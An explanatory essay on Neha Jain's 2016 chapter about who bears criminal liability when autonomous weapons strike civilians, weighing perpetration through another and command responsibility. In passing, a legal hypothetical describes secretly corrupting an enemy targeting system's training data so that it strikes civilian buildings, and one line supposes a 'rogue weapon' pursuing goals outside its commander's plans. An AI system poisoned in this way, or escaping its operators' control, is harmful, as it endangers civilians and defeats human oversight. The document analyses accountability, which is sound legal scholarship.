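# Neha Jain's "Autonomous Weapons Systems: New Frameworks for Individual Responsibility" (2016)

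## What the chapter asks and how it proceeds

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), a 22-page book chapter, the legal scholar Neha Jain asks who can bear criminal liability when such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The question belongs to international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. A court cannot try the weapon, and the people involved may all have neither intended nor foreseen the attack.

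### The author and the book

Jain was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota Law School when the chapter appeared. She is now a professor at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law and deputy director of Northwestern's Buffett Institute for Global Affairs. Her earlier work dealt with human perpetrators, especially her 2014 book *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*, which is about individual responsibility for collective crimes. In a project for which the University of Minnesota gave her an award in 2016, she asked whether senior leaders, who are generally far from the scene of an atrocity, should be the main focus of prosecution. Her earlier subject is closely related to AWS, because there too a person at a distance sets a killing in motion, though the weapon carries it out.

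The chapter is the thirteenth of fifteen in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume edited by Bhuta, Beck and colleagues, which Cambridge University Press published in August 2016. The book grew out of a two-day workshop that the European University Institute hosted in Fiesole in late April 2014. Its contributors include roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists of science. The book's front matter describes the subject as a phenomenon "which does not yet exist".

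That was true only of the more ambitious kind of AWS. Fleming's *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (2025) traces automatic target-seeking back to an American torpedo of 1943 that homed in on the sound of submarines. Newer systems have since come closer to the kind the book treats as hypothetical. A United Nations panel reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

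### Sparrow's argument

The worry behind the chapter is the "responsibility gap", the claim that for some harms done by an autonomous weapons system (AWS) there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase in 2004 for autonomous machines in general, and Robert Sparrow later applied the idea to weapons, as Oimann (2023) recounts in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems).

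Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the premise that in a just war someone must be answerable for the deaths of enemies, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. He then imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately and for bad reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

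Sparrow argues that the programmers are poor candidates for blame unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. If the machine learns from its surroundings, its choices may come to reflect that experience more than the original programming, and blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

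The commanding officer seems a more promising candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow allows that the same may hold for an AWS if its autonomy means only that it is unpredictable. He thinks autonomy must mean more than that, because armed forces expect smart weapons to hit the right target more reliably than dumb ones. It must mean that the machine makes choices, which the officer's orders influence but don't determine. On this view, it becomes unfair at some point to punish the officer for what the machine does.

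Sparrow also rejects holding the machine itself responsible. We could imprison it or scrap it, but he thinks nothing counts as punishment unless the one punished can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy, and he does not foresee such a machine. If somebody did build one, it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would still risk a death that matters. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the casualties or to the officer who takes the blame, and therefore unethical.

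An officer who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can steer it has chosen to give up control, and it is far from obvious that blaming the officer is unfair. Criminal lawyers have long worked on similar cases. The legal academic John Danaher complains that the debate over Sparrow's argument has often not included them. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, presents Jain's chapter as a welcome exception and summarises its argument.

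### What a prosecutor has to prove

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an AWS into a town, and it strikes a school. Classes are under way, there are no fighters in the building, and no human approved that particular target. If a soldier had fired on the building knowing it was a school, the case for a war crime would be straightforward. With the AWS, the legal position on the same facts varies considerably with what the commander wanted, knew or could have known.

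A prosecutor must show both an act that the law forbids, here an attack on civilians, and the mental element (mens rea), the state of mind that the crime requires. The mental element has four grades. A commander who sends the weapon in order to destroy the school acts with intent. One who is after something else in the town but is sure that the weapon will hit the school acts with knowledge. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, as when the commander launches the weapon after reading test reports in which it mistook schools for barracks. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. If a reasonable commander would also have missed the risk, the commander is not at fault.

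The grade matters because different crimes require different ones. Danaher's example is homicide. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, while recklessness, or in some cases gross negligence, is enough for manslaughter. Ignorance does not always excuse. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in teams of humans and AI, a badly informed person escapes blame unless their own actions kept them from being informed. A commander who never opened the test reports would struggle to claim that excuse.

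But the commander did not personally fire on the school, so the prosecutor also needs a form of liability, a rule that ties an accused person to an act someone else carried out. Ordering a crime and aiding one are familiar examples. The two that matter most in Jain's chapter are perpetration through another, which means committing a crime by using someone else as the instrument, and command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

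In these terms, the responsibility gap is a missing mental element. Abhimanyu George Jain (2021), a different scholar from Neha Jain, argues in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that where an algorithm carries out the conduct, no human has the state of mind the crime requires. How often that happens depends on which grade of mental element is enough for the crime. In *War torts*, published three months before Neha Jain's chapter, Crootof (2016) took the strict view that war crimes require a wilful act, meaning intent or recklessness. Crootof argued that AWS will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that in those cases no one can or should be criminally liable. Crootof's examples include the sinking of a cruise ship and the downing of a passenger jet.

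Oimann draws the boundary differently. Her "easy cases" are those in which someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, such as when an engineer programs it to target civilians. In her "hard cases", no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Crootof would not convict a commander who was merely careless about the school, but Oimann would not count the case as hard. Whether there is a gap in the school case can therefore depend on one's view of negligence, apart from any question about robots.

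### Part weapon, part combatant

Neha Jain begins with criminal law's assumption that an individual human being both does the act and takes the blame. She lists situations that already strain this assumption, such as when the one who acts is a collective like a corporation or a state, when the object of blame is not human, like a dangerous animal, or when it is a person whom the law exempts, like a child or someone who is insane. An autonomous weapons system raises difficulties found in all of these situations.

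It does so because, as Jain describes them, the actions of an AWS are partly those of a weapon and partly those of a combatant. A rifle plays no part in selecting its target, and a court tries the soldier who aimed it. In the school case the AWS selected the target, as a soldier would, but a commander launched it, a company built it, and programmers shaped how it tells a school from a barracks. Jain calls the weapon's conduct "enmeshed" with theirs.

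The AWS itself is not a viable defendant. Jain applies to it the old jibe that corporations have "no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked", and adds that an AWS arguably lacks the capacity to act in a way that deserves criminal liability. The Geneva Graduate Institute reports an apparent consensus among government delegations to the United Nations expert group on these weapons that legal responsibility will lie with the human. The delegations have mostly left open how this would work. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the question of how humans would answer in practice for violations involving AWS had not featured strongly in the policy debate. Jain had addressed the criminal side of that question six years earlier.

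Jain uses Christof Heyns's list of the people who might be responsible, which consists of software programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, military commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and the political leaders who authorise it. Heyns was then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions and also wrote the book's opening chapter. An incident may result from a malfunction, faulty programming or incorrect deployment, and different people come under suspicion in each case.

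Jain argues that no single account of responsibility will cover everyone on the list. She proposes treating their actions as creating a "web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and some civil (civil liability typically leads to compensation, without a conviction). She is right to say only that this "may be possible", because the web is useful only if at least one chain establishes someone's responsibility. Having five kinds of suspect in the school case does not mean that any of them had a guilty mind, and all of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

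Danaher's summary covers the criminal-law strands. He distinguishes two gaps. The first is between the weapon and the crime, and exists because a machine is not a fit subject of blame. The second is between the commander and the weapon, and exists because the weapon may do things the commander did not foresee or authorise. He concentrates on the commander.

### Strong and emergent autonomy

Whether the commander can be held responsible depends on what "autonomous" means, and Danaher quotes two definitions from the chapter. A system has strong autonomy (p. 304) if it can act "for reasons that are internal to it" and in light of its own experience. It has emergent autonomy (p. 305) if its behaviour depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors.

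A strongly autonomous weapon would strike the school for a reason of its own, much as Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers. An emergently autonomous one might strike it because several army trucks had parked outside, and that combination of shapes raised the estimated probability that the building was a barracks above a threshold. The Kargu-2, which classifies objects by machine learning, fits the emergent definition, but none of the existing weapons that Oimann surveys comes close to meeting the strong one.

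The distinction between strong and emergent autonomy organises the argument because it determines which legal tools fit easily. A strongly autonomous weapon resembles a human go-between, and the law already has many rules for people who commit crimes through others. The resemblance is weaker for a weapon with emergent autonomy, and the main difficulty is then the mental element, since the commander may have had no way to foresee what the weapon would do.

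Sparrow ranks the two cases in the opposite order. He thinks an officer can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, such as an artillery shell that goes astray, but not for a machine that really chooses. On Danaher's account of Jain, existing law deals better with the machine that chooses than with the unpredictable one. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, while the commander of a system that learns may not know what kinds of mistake it is liable to make, let alone how often.

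Jain takes doctrines that courts and legislatures developed for human beings and tests whether they can apply to AWS. Innocent agency comes from the common law, its counterpart from section 25 of the German Criminal Code, and command responsibility from international law, including the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. According to Danaher, she wants to find doctrines that would close the responsibility gap whichever kind of autonomy the weapon has. She had no data and no court rulings about AWS, so she argues by analogy. This can show that a rule's wording could cover the school case and that the reasons behind the rule still make sense there, but not that judges would agree. The Rome Statute expressly forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

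### Reception

In a March 2017 post, Danaher recommends the chapter as a thorough overview of the available doctrines, and draws on it for both the doctrines and the two definitions of autonomy. Later that year Danaher reviewed the whole volume in three pages for *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, and *Politics and the Life Sciences* published another review in November 2018. Jain's chapter shares its part of the book with only one other, in which Hin-Yan Liu distinguishes two types of responsibility issue that AWS raise. The editors' closing chapter, *Present futures* (2016), opens with more general matters, chiefly how debating an unrealised weapon helps to shape it. Other lawyers have since taken up Jain's question at much greater length. Gaeta and Bo, in *Introduction*, present a special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* that came out of a four-year Swiss project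 on AWS and war crimes, with the subtitle "Who is to Bear Criminal Responsibility?"

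## Using the weapon as an instrument of crime

Suppose the commander wants the school destroyed. According to the test reports, the weapon misclassifies buildings with several large trucks outside as barracks. The commander has read the reports, waits for a morning when delivery trucks are unloading at the school, and launches the weapon into the town. Nobody designates the school as a target, but the weapon selects and destroys it, as the commander hoped. In a variant, the commander wants to destroy a radio mast across the street and is not trying to harm the school, but is certain that the weapon will hit the school as well.

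Both commanders have a guilty mind, but the prosecutor still needs a form of liability. Complicity does not apply, because an accomplice helps or encourages someone else's crime and a weapon cannot commit crimes. Criminal lawyers faced the same problem long ago, in cases where people got a child or someone they had deceived to carry out the act.

### Innocent agency and the person behind

The common law answer is innocent agency, a doctrine that applies when someone uses a person who is not responsible for the act, typically because of youth, mental illness or ignorance. Danaher illustrates it with Grace, who wants to poison her husband without giving him the dose herself. She mixes the poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy does so without knowing about the poison and is guilty of nothing. A court treats his act as hers and convicts her of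 the killing. If Grace had hired a hitman, he would be a murderer in his own right and the prosecutor would not need the doctrine.

German lawyers reach the same result by asking who was in control. Under section 25 of the German Criminal Code, someone who commits an offence through another person is a perpetrator, not an accomplice. The person in control is the *Hintermann* (the person behind), and the one who carries out the act is the *Vordermann* (the person in front), though Danaher's summary switches the two labels. The person behind must dominate the will of the person in front, and Danaher gives three main ways of doing so: coercion, exploiting a mistake, and control of an organisation. Grace exploits a mistake, because her son thinks he is dealing only with sugar.

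Control of an organisation differs from the other cases. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders usually knows what he is doing, and a court can convict him too. According to the theory, the leader of a tightly run organisation controls the outcome as surely as Grace does, even though nobody has been deceived, because if one soldier refuses the order another will carry it out.

### Article 25(3)(a) and the Katanga case

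Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute similarly covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A prosecutor can therefore charge someone who uses another person to commit a crime, whether the person used is an innocent child or a guilty soldier.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, traces the International Criminal Court's use of the organisational theory to a September 2008 decision that the evidence against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui justified a trial. Prosecutors accused the two men of leading two Congolese militias. The judges found that the men controlled their organisations, that both organisations were hierarchical, and that compliance with the men's orders was "ensured" (ICC, 2008).

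Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice reports that the trial judges later applied the same "control over the crime" theory to Katanga. In 2014 they convicted him only as an accessory, because they found too little evidence that he had that degree of control. If the leader of an armed group can lack the required control, a commander whose weapon chooses its own targets might lack it too.

### Putting the weapon in front

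Jain applies the doctrine to a weapon with strong autonomy, one that acts for reasons of its own. On Danaher's account, the weapon takes the place of the person in front. Like Grace's son, it performs the act but lacks something it would need to be responsible. The commander is then the perpetrator of the strike, provided he or she intended the weapon to do what it did or knew that it would.

Of the three German routes, exploiting a mistake fits the school case best. The weapon misclassifies the building and the commander exploits the error, much as Grace exploits her son's ignorance. Coercion makes little sense for a machine that has nothing to fear. Control of an organisation looks more promising, since armed forces buy weapons that do as they are told, but it is hard to reconcile with strong autonomy. A weapon that might decide against the attack does not offer the assured compliance that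 the judges looked for in Katanga, and one that could never decide against an attack hardly seems strongly autonomous.

Still, the analogy shows a weakness in Sparrow's argument that an officer should not take the blame for choices the machine makes. Grace's orders did not determine her son's choice either, since he could have refused or forgotten, but nobody would think this excuses her.

### When the weapon departs from the plan

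Suppose instead that Grace's sugar is clean and she just wants her husband to have his tea. The boy takes the wrong jar and puts in rat poison. The father still dies and the boy is still innocent, but Grace has not killed anyone through her son. She might instead be accused of carelessness for keeping rat poison next to the sugar.

A commander who sends the weapon against a real barracks, but whose weapon strikes the school instead, is like this second Grace. As Danaher explains, perpetration through another requires intent or knowledge about the crime itself, so it does not cover a weapon that acts outside what the commander authorised. A court could apply the doctrine there only by lowering the mental element. Otherwise, it would have to turn to liability for failing to supervise.

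An example of such a departure comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Paola Gaeta, the international lawyer who led the Swiss project on AWS and war crimes, told the meeting about some Swiss artists who had programmed a "Random Darknet Shopper" to spend a set sum on hidden online markets. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. If the artists had wanted ecstasy and programmed it to buy some, they would just have been using a computer to buy drugs. Instead, they let it shop at random and accepted that it might buy something illegal. Gaeta thought that most commanders of AWS would be in a similar position, because they would accept the risk that the machine would choose the wrong target but not want it to. She said this would not be enough for the ICC, because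 the officer must intend the violation or know with certainty that it will occur.

Certainty is a demanding standard for a weapon that works with probabilities. The commander targeting the radio mast may know only that the weapon mistook buildings like the school for barracks in nine tests out of ten. Coco cites a proposal to infer intent where the user is "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result, and judges could disagree about whether nine in ten qualifies. The commander who wants the school destroyed cannot use this uncertainty as a defence, just as someone who fires at an enemy from too far away, hoping to kill, is a murderer if the bullet hits, however poor the odds were.

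### Whether a weapon is "another person"

Coco objects to Jain's approach because the Rome Statute requires the crime to be committed through another *person*, and an AI system is not one, at least not yet. Unlike Grace's son, whom she uses like an instrument, the weapon actually is one. Coco would therefore treat the commander as a direct perpetrator, as if he or she had personally pulled a trigger.

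Two other authors strengthen the objection. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the view that AWS lie somewhere between weapons and combatants, which is close to how Jain describes them. Spadaro relies on Marco Sassòli, who holds that the two differ in kind because human beings are subjects with legal obligations and weapons are objects. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, starts from the definition of the crime. Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack against them, even if nobody dies. Gaeta argues that whoever uses the weapon performs that act even if an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target, just as the user of a conventional missile does when it malfunctions and hits civilians. Whether the user had the state of mind the crime requires is a separate question.

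Many lawyers still accept the analogy. Coco names Abbott and Sarch, Ohlin, Winter, and Sassòli, who evidently sees no conflict between calling a weapon an object and treating its user as a perpetrator through another. Article 25(3)(a) gives their view some support because it does not require the intermediary to be responsible.

In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani describes a proposal to treat autonomous weapons as "unwitting intermediaries" through which people commit crimes. A person who had sufficient control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome would be liable. Zamani credits the proposal to Gaeta, though it is hard to reconcile with her 2024 argument that the user performs the act. It is also looser than the doctrine Jain borrows, because foreseeing a likely outcome is less than knowing that it will happen. Zamani acknowledges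 that the ICC has declined to base liability on foreseen risks.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, go further and speak of "digital co-perpetrators". They focus mainly on decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend targets that humans then approve. They would attach liability to people who knowingly rely on such systems in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. The label seems unhelpful to readers of the statute, since co-perpetrators ordinarily share a plan, software cannot agree to one, and liability under the proposal depends on what the humans knew.

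On the text, Coco has the better argument. If the commander is a direct perpetrator, judges do not have to stretch the word "person", and defence counsel cannot complain that they are extending the law by analogy. Coco adds that the distinction "is not particularly consequential", because the commander is a perpetrator either way. That is right for a weapon that reliably does what the commander expects, but it may be less so for an unreliable one. If the weapon misidentifies the school as a barracks only one time in three, a commander who launches it hoping for a hit hardly dominates it in the way the German theory requires. The same commander would still be a direct perpetrator, like a poor shot who fires at someone and happens to hit.

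As machines become more like people, Jain's analogy fits better, but Coco's account becomes harder to defend, because launching a weapon that weighs reasons of its own is not much like pulling a trigger. Together, the two accounts leave a commander who wants the school destroyed very little chance of escaping responsibility.

### The programmer as the person behind

People other than commanders could also misuse an AWS. For example, an engineer might hide a rule in the software that makes it classify schools as barracks, and a commander who knows nothing of this might launch the weapon in good faith. Perpetration through another applies here without modification because the engineer acts through a human being, exploiting the commander's mistake just as Grace exploits her son's.

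Coco discusses a similar case in which a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system. The unaware enemy forces then launch a weapon that strikes their opponents' hospitals, shelters or other civilian buildings that the data now marks as military. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, on the assumption that corrupting the data counts as an "attack". Sassòli, whom Coco cites, instead sees perpetration through another. His reading seems more natural, because it accounts for the deceived officers and does not require treating an edit to a dataset as an attack.

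Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, treats autonomous weapons as instruments of crime and programmers as possible perpetrators or co-perpetrators. She has no doubt that this covers deliberately programming a weapon to commit crimes. She finds causation a harder question, since months or years may separate the programming from the attack, and many other people make decisions in between. The usual starting point is the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the accused person's conduct. The test works well when someone fires a gun at another person's chest, but with a complex weapon, nearly everyone who contributed satisfies it.

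Bo sets two limiting conditions. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job. A failure caused by a badly designed algorithm for recognising buildings could meet both. One caused by wrong labels that someone else put on the training data generally would not, nor would one caused by enemy jamming that nobody could have anticipated. The engineer with the hidden rule meets the foresight condition because the rule is intended to cause a strike on a school. Bo's conditions matter more for programmers who meant no harm.

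Gaeta raises a different obstacle, which is that a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime with no particular war in view. She concludes that, in principle, they cannot be responsible for war crimes when the system fails. Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict, and that their control continues afterwards through the weapon's behaviour. The first point is stronger, because an engineer who adjusts target settings for next week's operation is plainly taking part in the war, whereas the second would seem to implicate the designer of any weapon still in service. If the engineer planted the rule years before the war began, an ordinary murder charge in a national court may be more likely to succeed than a war crimes charge.

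The link to the conflict is easiest to prove when programmers and commanders work together. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a system's false positives, a software engineer who overrides its safeguards, and a general who authorises the strike. The ICC could convict them as co-perpetrators only if they shared a common plan that was virtually certain to lead to a crime, and the plan would have failed without each person's contribution. Neither the engineer nor the general has to control the other for both to be guilty.

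## Treating the weapon as a subordinate

In a second version of the incident, the commander does not want to harm the school and sends the weapon into the town to attack fighters. An hour into the operation, reports arrive that the weapon is misidentifying civilians as fighters. The commander reads them and could recall the weapon, but leaves it running because the operation is otherwise going well, and that afternoon it strikes the school.

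Perpetration through another is hard to prove here because the commander neither wanted the strike nor knew it would happen. The commander's fault is failing to stop the weapon once the reports came in. Command responsibility deals with a similar failure by superiors who let their troops commit crimes. War crimes tribunals developed the doctrine after the Second World War, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the version the ICC applies.

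### The elements of command responsibility

Danaher, following Jain, gives three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to submit the matter to the authorities. Formal rank creates only a presumption of effective control, which the defence can rebut. In 2016, the judges who tried the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba listed ten factors that may indicate effective control. These include giving orders that troops obey, sending units into battle and withdrawing them, and controlling their weapons and money. They also include the ability to promote and discipline people, negotiate on the group's behalf, and represent its ideology in public.

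The knowledge test depends on who the superior is. Military commanders are liable if they knew of the crimes or "should have known", which is a negligence standard. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, which is closer to recklessness. The reports probably satisfy both tests in this version of the school case. The difference would matter if the superior had not read them, because judges at an earlier stage of the Bemba case took "should have known" to include a duty to find out what one's troops are doing.

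Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, consider what counts as knowledge when the information comes from a machine. They would not infer knowledge from a volume of data that nobody could interpret, and a warning that arrives nanoseconds before an attack may be useless. But they would not accept technical ignorance as an excuse, since a responsible commander learns what a weapon can and can't do before using it.

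The superior must also have failed to take "necessary and reasonable" measures, and what counts as such depends on what was possible at the time. Bemba won his appeal in 2018 partly because the trial judges had not allowed enough for the difficulty of commanding troops in another country. The commander in the school case faced no such difficulty and only had to recall the weapon.

Danaher adds requirements of causation and timing. Article 28 covers crimes that happen "as a result" of a failure to exercise proper control, but judges in the Bemba case disagreed about what this means. The trial judges accepted that it would be enough if the crimes would not have happened without the failure, while two of the appeal judges thought that no causal link was necessary. The strike on the school passes the stricter test, because the weapon would not have carried it out if it had been recalled. But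 ignoring reports could not have caused harm to civilians whom the weapon hit before the first report.

The superior must have had control when the crimes took place. If a new commander takes over the morning after a strike and does nothing about it, existing case law does not make the new commander liable. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree and think the new commander should have a duty to reprogram or withdraw the weapon.

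### How Jain uses the doctrine

Danaher presents Jain as applying existing law to a weapon with strong autonomy. On this account, if the three elements are present, the commander is responsible for what the weapon does, even when it goes beyond what he or she authorised.

Danaher thinks the unpredictability of emergent autonomy is a problem for this doctrine too, and Jain herself calls the conduct of an AWS "inherently unpredictable and dangerous". Unpredictability matters less in the second version of the incident, where the commander did not have to predict the errors because the reports described them.

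Spadaro reads the chapter differently. Citing pages 314–315, she lists Jain among scholars who propose "new configurations of the doctrine" to accommodate some wrongdoing by machines. She distinguishes them from Buchan and Tsagourias, who she says creatively interpret the existing doctrine.

The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Article 28 refers to a commander's "forces" and "subordinates", and whether readers think Jain is applying the article or changing it depends on whether they count a weapon as one of these. That does not fully explain why Spadaro separates her from Buchan and Tsagourias, so Jain may well have suggested some modification. Either way, her use of the doctrine depends on treating a machine as a subordinate, which Spadaro disputes.

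### Control over people and control over machines

Buchan and Tsagourias make the fullest case for the analogy. Most of what they say about cyber weapons applies equally to an AWS in a town. They argue that a commander's relationship with the weapon "resembles and replicates" the relationship with soldiers, because both make decisions within an organised system of command. A commander can give the weapon orders, monitor it, confine it to certain areas or targets, replace it and withdraw it. They hold that a weapon that does something unexpected is still carrying out the order but has processed the information differently, so it has not disobeyed. Only a rogue weapon, pursuing a goal outside its commander's plans, would be beyond effective control.

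Spadaro replies that commanders also replace, withdraw and restrict all other kinds of weapons, which nobody calls subordinates. She points out that promotion, discipline and ideology, which all appear on the Bemba list, make sense only for human beings. Military training also presupposes common sense and basic morality, and soldiers on whom it fails face the threat of punishment. A commander can't discipline an AWS or refer it for trial. Because effective control means being able to do such things, Spadaro concludes that a weapon cannot be under effective control in the sense the doctrine requires.

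Spadaro's point about punishment is weaker than the rest of her argument. The ICC's definition is worded as prevent *or* repress *or* submit the matter to the authorities, so a commander who can switch the weapon off arguably meets it. The Bemba trial judges also took "repress" to include restraining and holding back, which Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander can do to a machine by taking it out of the field. Spadaro's argument about the word "forces" is stronger. She reads it, in line with the laws of war, as organised armed forces, groups and units under responsible command, and a drone could be a member of such a unit only on a strained reading. Coco agrees with her that controlling a weapon differs in kind from controlling people.

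The analogy is also weak because a weapon becomes harder to control as it becomes more like a soldier. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control is questionable in such cases.

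Scharf and Bazzy extend the doctrine further. They call AI systems "digital subordinates" and would let courts treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias would exclude manufacturers and developers, and would include a programmer only in very exceptional circumstances, when the programmer shares control of the operation. Their narrower position is more plausible, because a procurement officer who signed the contract two years ago cannot recall the weapon from the town.

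### Whether there is an underlying crime

Spadaro's other objection applies even if a court accepts that the weapon is a subordinate. Spadaro argues that superiors answer for crimes their subordinates commit, and that a crime includes a mental element, which a machine cannot have.

Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine might qualify after all. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur, and they think a weapon can be aware of what it senses and of the results its code predicts. Their argument would not help the prosecutor in the school case, because the weapon classified the school as a military target, and a soldier who honestly made the same mistake would not have intended to attack civilians.

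They prefer to argue that the subordinate need only have committed the prohibited act. Commanders have to intervene before a crime is complete and need not know exactly who is responsible, so their duty can hardly depend on proof of a subordinate's state of mind. A soldier who kills civilians while mentally ill may not be guilty of any crime, yet a commander who stood by would still be liable. But if the soldier had killed in self-defence, the killing would have been lawful and the commander would not be liable.

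Spadaro answers that excuses like mental illness are exceptional, whereas a machine lacks the mental element in every case. One could add that a person who has an excuse may still have intent. A delusional soldier may intend to kill the people in front of him, and the law excuses him because he is not to blame for it. The example shows that a commander can be liable for the acts of a blameless subordinate, but not that the subordinate's intent is irrelevant.

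An older dispute about what command responsibility punishes underlies this. Buchan and Tsagourias think it punishes commanders for neglecting a duty. They rely on a 2005 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that a commander is not responsible "as though he had committed the crime himself". If the offence is the neglect, a harmful act by the weapon could plausibly trigger liability. But Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that Article 28 makes commanders responsible *for* their subordinates' crimes, and according to Spadaro most judges and scholars hold that view. Coco thinks the neglect theory could extend to AI systems, but only after the law develops significantly. As the law stands, Spadaro's reading is more likely to prevail at the ICC.

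States could amend the Rome Statute, but Spadaro doubts that they should. She fears that an amended doctrine would punish whoever was nominally in charge, whether or not they were at fault. That is a good reason to keep the knowledge requirement, but a weak objection to punishing someone who read the reports and left the weapon running.

### Superiors of human operators and programmers

The doctrine still applies when the subordinate is human. Suppose an operator watching the video feed sees that the next target is a group of civilians and lets the attack go ahead because he wants them dead. The operator has committed a war crime, and a commander who knew and did nothing is liable for it. The same goes for the superior of a programmer who deliberately builds such attacks into the software, provided the prosecutor can link the programmer to a war crime.

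If the operator has no guilty mind, the commander has no crime to answer for. Spadaro accepts that a weapon's first malfunction may therefore leave both without criminal liability. After that, they are on notice. If the operator uses the faulty weapon again with the state of mind the crime requires, the commander is liable for not preventing it. The commander may also have to take the system out of service until it is reprogrammed.

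Spadaro also uses the doctrine to work out what supervision should involve. Superiors should make sure that operators know how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it. They can limit where and how long it operates, and they should obtain reports on its attacks so that they can have the system corrected. They need to understand the technology well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. The laws of war separately require those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A breach of that rule can make the state responsible but is not itself an international crime.

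### The commander as a direct perpetrator

Since the weapon is probably not a subordinate, a prosecutor might do better to charge the commander with carrying out the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias note that when a court finds a commander liable both directly and as a superior for the same conduct, direct responsibility takes precedence and the position of command becomes a reason for a heavier sentence.

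One obstacle is that the commander had no guilty mind when launching the weapon, because no reports had come in yet. Coco's way around this is perpetration by omission, which could apply to a user who has a duty to stop the system, realises that it is acting unlawfully and deliberately does not intervene. A prosecutor could also argue that the commander was still using the weapon when the reports arrived. Similarly, a driver who accidentally stops on someone's foot, notices and refuses to move is still committing the act when he forms the intent to harm.

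The mental element then depends on which law the court applies. Coco describes a general who knows that an AWS has mistaken civilians for combatants but deploys it anyway. It then destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attack on civilians to be wilful, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this to include recklessness. Under that standard, Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator. The same reasoning applies to a commander who learns of the errors during the operation and continues it.

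At the ICC recklessness is not normally enough, so the prosecutor would again have to show virtual certainty. The more errors the reports describe and the more attacks are still to come, the closer the commander is to certainty. If the weapon is wrong about one target in ten, its errors are independent, and it has fifty more targets to engage, the chance that it will make no further mistakes is about one in two hundred. A prosecutor could say that the commander was virtually certain that the weapon would attack more civilians. The defence would reply that the charge concerns the school, where the risk of a mistake was only one in ten. If the reports had described just two errors in a long day of accurate strikes, with only a few targets left, even the chance of any further mistake would fall well short of certainty.

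## When nobody foresaw the attack

In a third version of the incident, the commander sends the weapon into the town to attack fighters, and no reports of errors arrive during the operation. The commander knows from the test results that the weapon occasionally attacks civilians by mistake, but the testers could not say when or why. The weapon strikes the school. Engineers later work out that it misidentified scaffolding on the roof as antennas, an error that never came up in testing.

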